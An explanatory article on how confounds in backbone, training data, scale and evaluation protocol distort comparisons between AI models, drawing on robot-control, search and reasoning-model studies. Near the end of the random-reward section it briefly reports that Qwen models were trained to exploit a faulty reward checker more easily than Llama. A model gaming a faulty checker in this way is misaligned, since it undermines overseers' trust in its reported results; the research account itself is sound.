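# Fair comparison of AI models that differ in backbone, training data and scale

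## What a comparison between two AI models can show

Researchers judge AI models largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. A paper that introduces a new model normally lists its scores in a table beside those of earlier models, and most readers look for the highest number in each column. But the models in such a table usually differ in more than one way. Their developers started from different pretrained models (models already trained on a large and general body of data), added different data of their own, and used amounts of computation that can differ by factors of hundreds. Capability scores, such as the share of mathematics problems a model solves, and safety scores, such as how often a model refuses a harmful request, both reflect everything that went into the model and the test.

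### What goes into a score

Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, called the performance of a vision model "a product of the architecture, training methods and scaling strategy", and improved one model step by step to measure the effect of each change. They began with ResNet-200, an older image classifier, which correctly classified 79.0 per cent of the test pictures in ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs). Newer training methods alone raised this to 82.2 per cent, and two small changes to the architecture then raised it to 83.4. If someone had published the new architecture together with the newer training methods and compared the result with the original 79.0, readers could have credited the architecture with the whole gain of 4.4 points, although it added only 1.2.

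Models today need a longer list of ingredients. The architecture is the design of the network: which layers it has and how they connect. The backbone is the pretrained model on which a developer builds a system. The training corpus is all the data the finished model has learned from, including whatever the backbone saw before the developer got hold of it. Scale means the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the amount of training data and the compute, or arithmetic, that training used, the same three quantities that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put under that word. The training recipe covers the optimiser (the rule for updating parameters), the learning-rate schedule, the order of the data, the stages of training and the effort that went into tuning. Last comes the evaluation protocol, which is everything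 the evaluator fixes at test time: prompts, tools, reasoning budget, number of attempts, serving software and scoring. In shorthand:

score = f(architecture, backbone, corpus, scale, recipe, protocol)

Comparing two models gives a single difference in score, but up to six differences between the models may have produced it. These six are not independent, because a developer's choice of backbone also largely determines the training corpus and scale.

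This is easy to see in robot control, where the backbone is a separate part. To build a robot controller called a vision-language-action model (VLA), developers take a model that already connects images with language and train it further until it outputs movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, a 2023 model that wrote robot actions as if they were text. Many newer designs add a separate network, the action head, to produce the movements. In the system described in *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the backbone processes the camera images and the instruction. The action head then uses the result, along with the position of the robot's joints and gripper, to produce a short run of future movements.

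VLAs also show clearly that a model's score depends on the evaluation protocol. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) write the success rate as S(m, c), the expected result of model m under conditions c. One condition they varied is how many movements the robot carries out before the model gets a new observation. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the controller runs at 20 movements a second. A VLA named π0.5 has a default of fifty movements per observation, so the arm moves for two and a half seconds before the model sees the scene again. Another, X-VLA, has a default of thirty. At these defaults, X-VLA's success rate on LIBERO's object-handling tasks was 99.0 per cent and π0.5's was 85.7 per cent. When both carried out ten movements per observation, with no retraining, they were nearly tied, with π0.5 at 98.2 per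 cent and X-VLA at 97.8 per cent.

### Putting a number on scale

"Larger" can mean twice as large or several hundred times as large, so it helps to have a figure. The usual estimate of training compute goes back to Kaplan and colleagues:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processed in training. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, adding 4.

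Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 1.8 × 10²² operations. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 350 times as many. A reader who compared only the parameter counts would estimate the gap at about 23 times.

The formula is approximate, but its error is too small to matter for a gap this large. It omits some of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted more fully for three of the Llama 2 language models and got totals between 1.12 and 1.20 times 6ND.

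Choices about what to count can matter more. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the network's sub-networks, the "experts", run for any given token, so N should count only the active parameters. The largest backbone in *ScaleVLA* is a mixture-of-experts model, so although it has 276 times the parameters of the smallest, it does not need 276 times the arithmetic to process a token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to that research organisation's database of models, includes the pretraining of any base model in a system's training compute and records fine-tuning (the further training of a pretrained model) separately. By that rule, a robot controller's training compute includes all of its backbone's pretraining, even if its developers trained only a small action head.

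Compute estimates need separate terms for later stages of training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 6N per token for fine-tuning on worked examples, the same as for pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and learns from their scores, so the paper adds one forward pass to generate each token and another for a reference model to process it, for a total of about 10N per generated token.

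Often the obstacle is that N or D is not reported. Among 43 works on robot manipulation, Kadam and Parsa found eleven that gave no parameter count for the deployed controller and only 16 that gave a single count of robot episodes. Epoch AI treats even the entries it labels "confident" as accurate only to within about a factor of three, so the ratio between two of them could be off by a factor of up to about nine. An error that large could account for all of a fivefold gap, but not a 350-fold one.

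### Choosing a system and explaining a gain

A system comparison shows which complete model does better under stated conditions. This is enough for someone picking a model for a job, who doesn't need to know why it does better. A researcher deciding what to build next does need to know why, and so needs a component comparison, which measures how much one part, such as the architecture or a training method, changes the score.

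A comparison between two models can show which one performs better without showing why. Kadam and Parsa report that OpenVLA, an open 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, outperformed the 55-billion-parameter RT-2-X. A laboratory choosing between the two for similar tasks can pick OpenVLA on this evidence, and it is also cheaper to run. But the result doesn't show whether OpenVLA did better because of its architecture, its backbone, its 970,000 curated robot episodes or some mixture of these.

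What stands in the way is confounding. A confound is a difference between two models, other than the one under study, that also affects the score, and it can do worse than blur a result. Consider an invented case. Two teams have each devised a way of training a robot controller, method A and method B. Team A can afford only a weaker backbone and team B has a stronger one. If somebody ran all four combinations, the success rates would be these:

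| | Weaker backbone | Stronger backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 62% | 77% |
| Method B | 55% | 70% |

In a hypothetical comparison of two robot systems, method A's success rate is 7 points higher than method B's on either backbone, and the stronger backbone adds 15 points to either method. Team A publishes 62 per cent with method A on the weaker backbone, team B publishes 70 per cent with method B on the stronger one, and nobody runs the other two combinations. The published results correctly show that team B's system succeeds more often. But they are misleading evidence about the methods, because team B's 8-point lead comes from its backbone, which outweighs method A's advantage.

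The remedy is a controlled comparison, in which the models differ, as far as possible, only in the part under study. Either column of the invented table would be one, but having both is better because the effect of one part can depend on another (an interaction). Bello and colleagues found, for example, that lowering weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, reduced a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy by 1.0 point when they used no other safeguard against overfitting, but raised it by 0.5 points when they used three others. Testing only one of those settings would have suggested a wrong general rule about weight decay.

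Kadam and Parsa list confounded comparisons as one of their field's persistent problems, because a new architecture usually comes with new data, a new backbone and a new training schedule. *VLANeXt*, which re-examines VLA designs within one framework, argues that inconsistent training and testing make it hard to tell which design choices matter. *StarVLA-α* (2026) compared action heads with the backbone and recipe held fixed, since differences in these had often confounded earlier comparisons. Heads that output continuous movements beat one that output discrete tokens on nearly all benchmarks, while the choice among the continuous heads made little difference. The second finding is conditional on a strong backbone, so the choice may matter more with a weaker one.

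The same problem arises outside robotics. In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) object that researchers often compare general-purpose pretrained models at only one or a few sizes, without matching the compute and with training data that outsiders can't access. It is then hard or impossible to tell whether the algorithm, the data or the compute produced the difference, or whether it would hold at another size. They therefore compare scaling curves (fitted lines showing how error falls as compute or data grows) instead of single scores.

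### One table, two kinds of evidence

The main LIBERO results in *ScaleVLA* contain both a controlled comparison and an uncontrolled one. These are the average success rates over four groups of tasks:

| Model | Success (%) | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | Earlier publication |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | Earlier publication |
| CoT-VLA | 83.9 | Earlier publication |
| Qwen3-VL-2B backbone | 91.2 | Shared training setup |
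| Cosmos-Reason2-2B backbone | 90.7 | Shared training setup |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B backbone | 93.7 | Shared training setup |
| Qwen3-VL-32B backbone | 93.6 | Shared training setup |
| Cosmos-Reason2-32B backbone | 94.0 | Shared training setup |
| ScaleVLA (552B backbone) | 96.1 | Shared training setup |

For the lower six rows, Yu and colleagues used the same action head design, starting values, demonstrations and training budget. They froze the backbones and trained only the action side. The rise from 90.7 to 96.1 is therefore good evidence that the backbone matters, but weaker evidence that its size matters, because the 552-billion-parameter model also belongs to a different family, with a different corpus and architecture. The Cosmos-Reason2 rows come closer to isolating size. Scores there rise by 3.3 points from 2 to 32 billion parameters, with nearly all of the gain reached by 8 billion.

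π0, with 3.3 billion parameters, scores slightly higher than both 32-billion-parameter backbones, but this does not show that its backbone is as good as theirs. π0's developers trained it on about 10,000 hours of robot data, whereas every action head in the lower rows started from random values. The protocol is also in doubt. On the object-handling tasks, π0's published score is 98.8 per cent, but Ide and colleagues measured 70.5 per cent at the default settings of the version they ran, and 87.3 per cent with ten movements per observation. The version, the software or the settings could explain the difference, and the published numbers are not enough to tell which.

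Evaluators who cannot remove such differences can still report a model's score as a "reference row", which shows readers roughly what other systems reach. They leave the model out of the ranking and draw no conclusion about which part made it better or worse. OpenVLA's 76.5 should be read this way. Kadam and Parsa report that a later fine-tuning recipe raised OpenVLA's score on LIBERO from 76.5 to 97.1 per cent, higher than any row in the table. Among other changes, the recipe had the model output continuous movements several at a time.

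## When the backbone explains a gain credited to the method

In the invented case of the two robot teams, the scores for all four combinations revealed that team B's 8-point lead came from its backbone. Running both methods on both backbones in this way is called a two-by-two design. It splits the published gap into a method effect and a backbone effect:

(B on stronger) − (A on weaker) = [(B on stronger) − (A on stronger)] + [(A on stronger) − (A on weaker)] = −7 + 15 = 8

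Calculating how much of the gain comes from the backbone and how much from the method requires running A, the older method, on the stronger backbone. This is usually the fix that takes the least work.

A method's effect can also change with the backbone, as it does in these invented scores:

| | Backbone X | Backbone Y |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60 | 72 |
| Method B | 58 | 76 |

B is 2 points worse than A on X, but it is 4 points better on Y. The interaction is the difference between these two method effects:

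interaction = [(B on Y) − (A on Y)] − [(B on X) − (A on X)] = 4 − (−2) = 6

The interaction was zero for the two robot teams, so a single number was enough to describe the method effect. With an interaction of 6, how much B adds depends on the backbone, and the average effect of +1 is wrong for both backbones.

Interactions are also hard to measure, because they combine the chance errors of four scores. If each score has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 7, and the interaction has a standard error of 10. An interaction of 6 points would be too small to distinguish from chance.

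Real interactions can be much larger. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), the paper that introduced a robot-control backbone called VLAct, includes a test that amounts to a two-by-two design. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) started from Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that connects images with language, and trained it further on robot data with an action head known as OFT, which outputs movements directly. The researchers then attached a fresh action head and fine-tuned the whole model for RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. The fresh head was either OFT again or a head called PI, which turns random noise into movements step by step. These were the success rates:

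| | Fine-tuned with OFT head | Fine-tuned with PI head |
|---|---|---|
| Original backbone | 61.7% | 60.5% |
| Backbone further trained with OFT head | 78.8% | 55.1% |

The extra training raised the score by 17.1 points with the OFT head and lowered it by 5.4 points with the other, so its effect differed by 22.5 points between the two heads. Each score comes from 5,000 simulated trials, so chance variation across trials can't explain a difference this large. The paper's explanation is that the backbone learns to store information about actions in a form that suits the head it trained with. A study that used only the OFT head would have reported a large gain, with no sign that it depended on the head.

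### Nine backbones under one action head

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the backbone and held nearly everything else fixed. They gave nine open vision-language models the same kind of small action head, which added less than 1 per cent to the number of parameters. They trained all the parameters on the same robot data, with the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps for each benchmark. Every model received one camera image and the instruction, but not the position of the robot's joints.

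They tested the models in three simulators. In Calvin, the model attempts five tasks in a row in a scene whose colours it has not seen, and the score is the average number of tasks completed per sequence, over 1,000 sequences. SimplerEnv is a simulated test for models trained on recordings of real robots. LIBERO-Long is the group of ten long tasks within LIBERO.

| Backbone | Parameters (billions) | Calvin (out of 5) | SimplerEnv (%) | LIBERO-Long (%) |
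|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.8 | 3.856 | 48.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.3 | 4.057 | 46.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 | 4.142 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.4 | 3.943 | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 | 4.035 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 31.1 | 4.075 | 44.8 | 46.8 |
| PaliGemma-1 | 2.9 | 3.506 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| PaliGemma-2 | 3.0 | 3.406 | 57.3 | 46.2 |
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 | 3.096 | 60.4 | 55.0 |

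The most telling comparison involves π0, which combines PaliGemma-1 with an elaborate action head. Zhang and colleagues moved π0's architecture into their own pipeline, without its original robot data or joint-position input. There it scored 3.509 on Calvin, while PaliGemma-1 with the small head scored 3.506. The elaborate head therefore added nothing measurable on Calvin, but a reader who compared π0 only with Qwen3-VL-2B, which scored 4.142, might have concluded that the head did harm. π0's leads on SimplerEnv (60.4 to 55.3) and LIBERO-Long (46.0 to 44.2) are too small to establish that the head helps. These results are not evidence about the released π0, which was pretrained on its own robot data.

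Pretraining the backbone matters. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 4.057 on Calvin when Zhang and colleagues started from its pretrained weights, and 1.769 when they trained the same architecture from random starting values. But the best pretrained backbone depends on the simulator. Kosmos-2 came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv. The paper's text also ranks Kosmos-2 first on LIBERO-Long, but its table has Qwen3-VL-2B ahead by 55.8 to 55.0, a gap too small to separate them with 500 trials each.

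A backbone's scores on ordinary image-and-language tests did not reliably predict its robot performance either. The correlation between the two was 0.84 on Calvin, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on LIBERO-Long. With nine data points, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations of at least about 0.67 in either direction, so the two negative figures are compatible with no relationship. The positive figure also calls for some caution, because Zhang and colleagues estimated general ability from different tests for different families and marked down PaliGemma and Kosmos using their own judgement.

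They also tried seven versions of the Qwen2.5-VL backbones with extra training on tasks closer to robotics, such as pointing at objects or judging distances. All seven did slightly worse on Calvin than the originals, by 0.009 to 0.181 tasks.

### How far the nine-backbone ranking can be trusted

The SimplerEnv column rests on 96 trials per backbone, 24 for each of four tasks. For a success rate near one half, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 96), or about 5 points. It falls to between 3 and 4 points when calculated task by task, because some tasks had success rates near 0 or 100 per cent. Even with this smaller error, nine equally good backbones would typically show a gap of about 10 points between first and last by chance. The observed gap is 15.6 points, so some of the differences are probably real, but Kosmos-2's lead over PaliGemma-2 or Qwen3-VL-8B is not reliable. The Calvin results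 are much more precise, with standard errors of around 0.06 tasks, and Kosmos-2 trails the leader there by more than one task.

Zhang and colleagues added to the uncertainty by reporting the best result from several checkpoints (saved stages of training) and three ways of executing the predicted movements. On SimplerEnv, the reported score is the highest of up to thirty noisy scores, so it will tend to overstate how good a model is. This bias partly cancels in comparisons among the nine backbones, since all were scored the same way, but it may not cancel in comparisons with scores copied from other papers.

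Extra inputs can also explain a gain credited to the method. ThinkAct is a robot model that Zhang and colleagues list for reference. Its developers started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and added reinforcement learning, and its published LIBERO-Long score is 70.9, against 45.0 for the same backbone with the small head. Zhang and colleagues suspect that ThinkAct leads because it also receives the robot's joint positions, so the 26-point gap may not come from reinforcement learning. On SimplerEnv, ThinkAct scored 43.8, slightly below the plain backbone's 46.8.

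Using the same training settings for every backbone may also favor some over others. Zhang and colleagues tried four learning rates on Calvin and found that the ranking held, but they tested only the two Qwen2.5-VL models and PaliGemma-1. They did not test Kosmos-2, whose rank changes most between simulators.

In one of their experiments, freezing the vision encoder (the part that processes images) during robot training lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's Calvin score by 1.0 tasks and PaliGemma-1's by 3.0. On SimplerEnv, PaliGemma-1 led Qwen2.5-VL-3B by 7 points when the whole model was trained, but trailed it by 11 when the encoder was frozen. The *ScaleVLA* comparison froze its backbones entirely, so its ranking may not hold for teams that train theirs.

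### Design choices that survive control

Two large studies offer evidence on which of the field's favourite methods still help when the backbone stays the same. *StarVLA-α* used Qwen3-VL throughout. In *VLANeXt Family*, an extended version of the *VLANeXt* study, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran more than 500 experiments, starting from a simple design like RT-2's and keeping the changes that helped.

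The advantage of continuous output is the safest finding because it holds in two backbone families. *StarVLA-α* found an advantage of about 30 points for continuous heads on the SimplerEnv tasks that Zhang and colleagues used. Wu and colleagues also found an advantage, and their backbone at that stage was Llama 3.2. Both studies found that showing the model earlier camera frames mostly failed to help and often hurt, but both used Qwen3-VL for those tests.

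Wu and colleagues then removed five of their chosen ingredients, one at a time, from five variants of the finished system, a test that few robotics papers include. The variants were built on three sizes of Qwen model and on the video generator WAN2.2. Every removal lowered the LIBERO score in every variant. Predicting single movements instead of several at once lowered the score by 4.1 to 9.8 points, and taking away the second camera lowered it by 3.8 to 11.8. Removing an extra training penalty on the frequencies in the robot's motion lowered it by 2.3 points in one variant but by only 0.1 in another, which is too little to count as a replication.

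*StarVLA-α* tested three datasets for training on extra robot data before fine-tuning, and whether this pretraining helped depended on the dataset, the target robot and the number of demonstrations. With 50 demonstrations per task on RoboTwin, the plain backbone scored 50.3 per cent. Pretraining on randomised RoboTwin data raised this to 79.7, while pretraining on Open X-Embodiment, a large collection from many different robots, lowered it to 30.2. When the researchers added 500 further demonstrations per task, the RoboTwin pretraining added only 0.6 points. On RoboCasa-GR1, a simulated benchmark for a humanoid robot, all three datasets lowered the score, from 53.8 to between 27.8 and 35.4.

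The two studies that compared backbone families disagree about whether a stronger backbone gives a better robot controller. Wu and colleagues found that it does. On LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered cameras, lighting and layouts, PaliGemma scored 18.9 per cent on one group of tasks, Qwen3-VL-2B 53.7 and Qwen3-VL-4B 64.8. They suggest that their larger action head can make use of a strong backbone, while the small head in *VLM4VLA* cannot. Neither team has run the two-by-two test (small and large head, weak and strong backbone) that would check for this interaction.

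Some evidence goes against this explanation. *StarVLA-α* also used a small head, and moving from Qwen3-VL-2B to 4B still added 18.1 points on SimplerEnv. Zhang and colleagues' own SimplerEnv scores also rise, from 49.0 to 56.3 to 58.3, across the 2B, 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL. The studies disagree mainly about PaliGemma, which did well on SimplerEnv and badly on LIBERO-Plus. The choice of benchmark could explain this disagreement at least as well as the size of the head.

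### When only the backbone's weights change

*Beyond Data Scaling* compares VLAct with the Qwen3-VL-4B it came from, using the same head, fine-tuning data, optimiser and budget. Only the backbone's weights (its learned parameters) differ, and the paper attributes gains of 7.6 to 21.4 points "to the backbone alone". The smallest gain was on LIBERO-Plus, where the score rose from 75.0 to 82.6 per cent, and the largest was on VLA-Arena, where it rose from 33.4 to 54.8.

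This is a fair description of where the gain sits, but it only partly explains the cause, because the new weights come from extra robot data as well as a new training recipe. The paper's tests allow a rough division between the two. With 50 demonstrations per task on RoboTwin, further training with the OFT head alone raised the score from 61.7 to 78.8. Training with several heads at once, which is the paper's distinctive idea, added another 1.7 points, bringing the score to 80.5. It added more, 4.3 points, when the model was used with a different head called GR00T.

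The stated range also leaves out the smaller gains. On RoboTwin with 500 extra demonstrations per task, VLAct led by 4.3 points in clean scenes and 2.5 in randomised ones. On RoboCasa-GR1 it led by 5.2 points, 54.0 against 48.8. *StarVLA-α* had reported 53.8 on that benchmark for what appears to be the same combination of Qwen3-VL-4B and a simple regression head, and against that baseline VLAct's lead would be 0.2 points. The two papers share some authors, and VLAct builds on StarVLA-α's software. On RoboTwin with few demonstrations, the baseline scored higher in *Beyond Data Scaling* (61.7) than in *StarVLA-α* (50.3), so there is no sign that anyone picked a weak baseline. But scores for the same backbone and head can evidently differ by 5 to 11 points between two papers, as much as many of the gains that papers report.

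### Search methods that change rank with the language model

Methods built on language models have the same problem. Query reformulation is a good example because the method is easy to separate from the model. A language model rewrites or expands a search query, and an ordinary search engine runs it. In *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation*, Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues (2026) ran ten methods on four models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-7B. They scored the ranking of the first ten results on a scale from 0 to 1.

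They then split the variation among the scores into parts, which extends the two-by-two arithmetic to a table of ten by four:

score = overall average + method effect + model effect + remainder

The remainder is the variance that the average effects of method and model don't explain. On DL-HARD, a set of 50 difficult web queries, methods accounted for 75.7 per cent of the variance, models for 8.4 and the remainder for 16.0. On the average of six collections from other domains, the shares were 54.5, 23.3 and 22.2 per cent. Bigdeli and colleagues sometimes call the remainder the interaction, but their table labels it "Interaction + residual", and one score per combination of method and model isn't enough to separate the two. The interaction therefore accounts for at most 16.0 per cent of the variance on DL-HARD and 22.2 per cent on the six-collection average. Most differences between methods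 carry over from one model to another, but the ranking of methods with close scores may change.

The rank correlations between models are more surprising. A rank correlation is 1 when the methods rank in the same order on both models and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The rankings on Qwen2.5-72B and 7B were similar, with correlations of 0.86 on DL-HARD and 0.77 on the other collections. The rankings on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano were much less similar, at 0.35 and 0.52, although the models belong to the same family. GPT-4.1's ranking was much closer to that of Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.81 and 0.83. Testing methods on a second model size from the same family is therefore a useful check, because it may well change their ranking.

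The methods also depend on the search engine. MUGI, a method that adds invented passages to the query, raised the average score over nine collections from 0.421 to 0.526 with GPT-4.1 as the model and an engine that matched keywords. With SPLADE, a neural engine that already adds related terms, the same rewritten queries lowered the score from 0.539 to 0.509. Papers on query reformulation have mostly tested with keyword engines.

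### Rewards decided by a coin toss

The best-known warning comes from training language models to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each mathematics problem, and a program scores them against the known solution. In 2025 Shao and colleagues replaced these scores with random numbers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty checkers, reports that correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 test by 29.1 points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards.

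Suppose a team tests a new reward only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and gains 22 points over the untrained model. That is less than a point more than the same backbone gains from random rewards. The team would have discovered this if it had also trained the backbone with a random reward.

The usual algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, and with random rewards the resulting updates cancel out on average. To explain how a model can still improve, Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a safeguard that stops any update from raising a token's probability above 1 + ε times its old value. If ε is 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.10, while a token with a probability of 0.05 can gain only 0.01. Clipping would then favour whatever the model already tends to do, and Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, which works well on these problems.

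Others dispute this. One rival explanation is contamination, in which training revives memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) investigates this possibility inside the model. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated a limit on how much clipping can contribute and found it too small to act as a learning signal. They also obtained similar gains from random rewards with Llama and QwQ models, which is evidence against contamination of Qwen-Math being the full explanation. However, QwQ and Qwen come from the same developer, so Llama is the only separate family in their set. Oertell and colleagues, whose work Chen and colleagues discuss, found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithms and the evaluation.

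A newer experiment suggests that the distinction between Qwen and other models is too coarse. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. Adding a standard instruction to solve a mathematics problem sharply changed the outcome. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. On this account, random rewards can strengthen a useful behaviour in any model family if the starting model has that behaviour and the prompt brings it out.

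The cause is still open, because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models, but all sides agree that what the starting model can already do may outweigh the effect of the reward. This applies to unwanted behaviour too. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3.1-8B was hard to train to exploit a faulty checker, even after priming, unlike Qwen models of similar size. A test on Llama alone would have made the training method look safer than it is.

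### How many backbones a claim needs

A claim that a method improves Qwen3-VL-4B needs one backbone, provided that the older method ran on it too. Most papers want to claim more than this, and then the backbones become a sample. If the gain over k backbones has average d and standard deviation s, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average gain is

d ± t × s / √k

where t is a multiplier that shrinks as k grows. Take a method whose gain varies between backbones with a standard deviation of 3 points. The margin is ±27 points with two backbones, ±7.5 with three, ±4.8 with four and ±3.1 with six. A 5-point average gain could thus be told apart from zero with four backbones but not with three.

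Four backbones are therefore a sensible minimum for a general claim. More may be needed, because the formula assumes that the backbones are independent, and models from one family share much of their training data. Four Qwen models, for example, might all have shown a gain from the random reward. The four should come from at least two families, preferably three, and include two sizes of one family, since the results for GPT-4.1 and its nano version differed so much. For language models, at least one should have a public training corpus, as OLMo 2 does, so that others can check whether it contains the test questions. Robotics urgently needs results from outside the Qwen family, because most of the controlled studies there use Qwen models.

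Authors should also report the gain for each backbone alongside the average. If a method raises the score by 8 points on three backbones and lowers it by 4 on the fourth, the average gain of 5 is little help to someone using the fourth.

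## When training data favours one model on the test

Much of what a backbone contributes comes from its training data. Suppose that model X scores 8 points higher than model Y on a mathematics test. X's developers may have used more or better text, which made X stronger at mathematics in general. They may instead have trained X on the test task, using thousands of problems that resemble the benchmark's task or format but include none of its questions. A third possibility is contamination, where the training corpus included the benchmark's own questions or answers and X may have memorised some of them. In its experiments, *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise counts further pretraining on a test set as contamination, but not further pretraining on other material from the same domain.

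Which of these differences a fair comparison should remove depends on its purpose:

| Difference in data | Choosing a model to use as it is | Choosing a model to fine-tune | Measuring the effect of an architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality and amount | Keep | Keep | Remove |
| Training on the test task | Keep, if the job resembles the test | Remove | Remove |
| Contamination | Remove | Remove | Remove |

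Someone who will use a model without fine-tuning benefits from its earlier training on the task, provided that their job resembles the test. A team that plans to fine-tune benefits little, because it will train whichever model it chooses on the task anyway. Contamination, which is training on the benchmark's own problems, helps nobody because users have different problems to solve.

### Newer and older models at equal compute

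In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much training on the test task distorts comparisons between models. They compared 56 base models (pretrained models not yet trained as assistants) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The models date from March 2021 to June 2024, so the results describe that period. The main benchmarks were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

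They divided the models at November 2023 because technical reports began around then to describe practices that could amount to training on the test task. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo had put instruction data (example requests with good answers) into pretraining. StableLM 2's developers had rewritten some of their data to look more like benchmark tasks. Google and Meta had used benchmark scores to choose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3.

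To compare the two groups at equal compute, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted this formula to the scores:

A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy and C is its pretraining compute. r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU, where each question has four options, and about 0 on GSM8K. The threshold c_e is the value of log C at which models start to do better than guessing. The first term is zero below c_e, and above it accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for a model from after November 2023 and 0 for an older one (it is not the number of parameters). ε is the error. The terms in α and r cancel for two models with the same compute, so θ is the average accuracy advantage of the newer model.

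θ can also be expressed as an equivalent increase in compute. If accuracy rose by 0.2 (an invented figure) for every tenfold increase in compute, a θ of 0.073 would equal the gain from multiplying compute by 10^(0.073/0.2), or about 2.3.

The newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task data and tested them again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The gap shrank to half a point on each benchmark, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The older models gained far more than the newer ones, and many that had scored no better than chance improved by ten points or more.

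If practice at the task explains the original gap, then fine-tuning some of the older models on the task should recreate it, and it did. The fine-tuned older models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than older models without the fine-tuning. After both groups received further fine-tuning, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

Another check changed the format of the questions but not their content. ARC tests school-level knowledge and HellaSwag tests common sense. Both usually use a "cloze" format, in which the prompt doesn't list the options and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this format, the gaps between newer and older models were only 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag, neither of them significant. When the researchers listed the options with letters, as MMLU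 does, the gaps grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points. Newer models were evidently better at answering multiple-choice questions, with little sign of greater knowledge. Consistent with this, the gap on MMLU disappeared when the researchers converted it to cloze format.

| Comparison | Gap before equal fine-tuning | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
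| Older models with and without practice, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without practice, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models, ARC as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older models, HellaSwag as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The table gives the sizes of the gaps in points. None of the gaps in the last column is statistically significant.

Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 at equal compute, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same curve. Models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21. Practice also lowered c_e, the amount of pretraining compute at which models begin to beat guessing. For older models on MMLU, it fell from about 1.3 × 10²² operations before fine-tuning to about 5.6 × 10²⁰ after 64,000 practice examples, some 23 times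 lower. Many small models that seemed to lack the ability were apparently just unfamiliar with the format.

### What the adjusted gaps leave open

A gap that is not statistically significant may still be real. In a related regression, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated how much of the newer models' advantage did not come from training on the test task. On MMLU the estimate was −0.4 points with a standard error of 0.9, which rules out an advantage of more than about 2 points. On GSM8K it was 0.0 with a standard error of 3.2, so the conclusion is much less firm than for MMLU, because a true advantage of 6 points would still fit the data.

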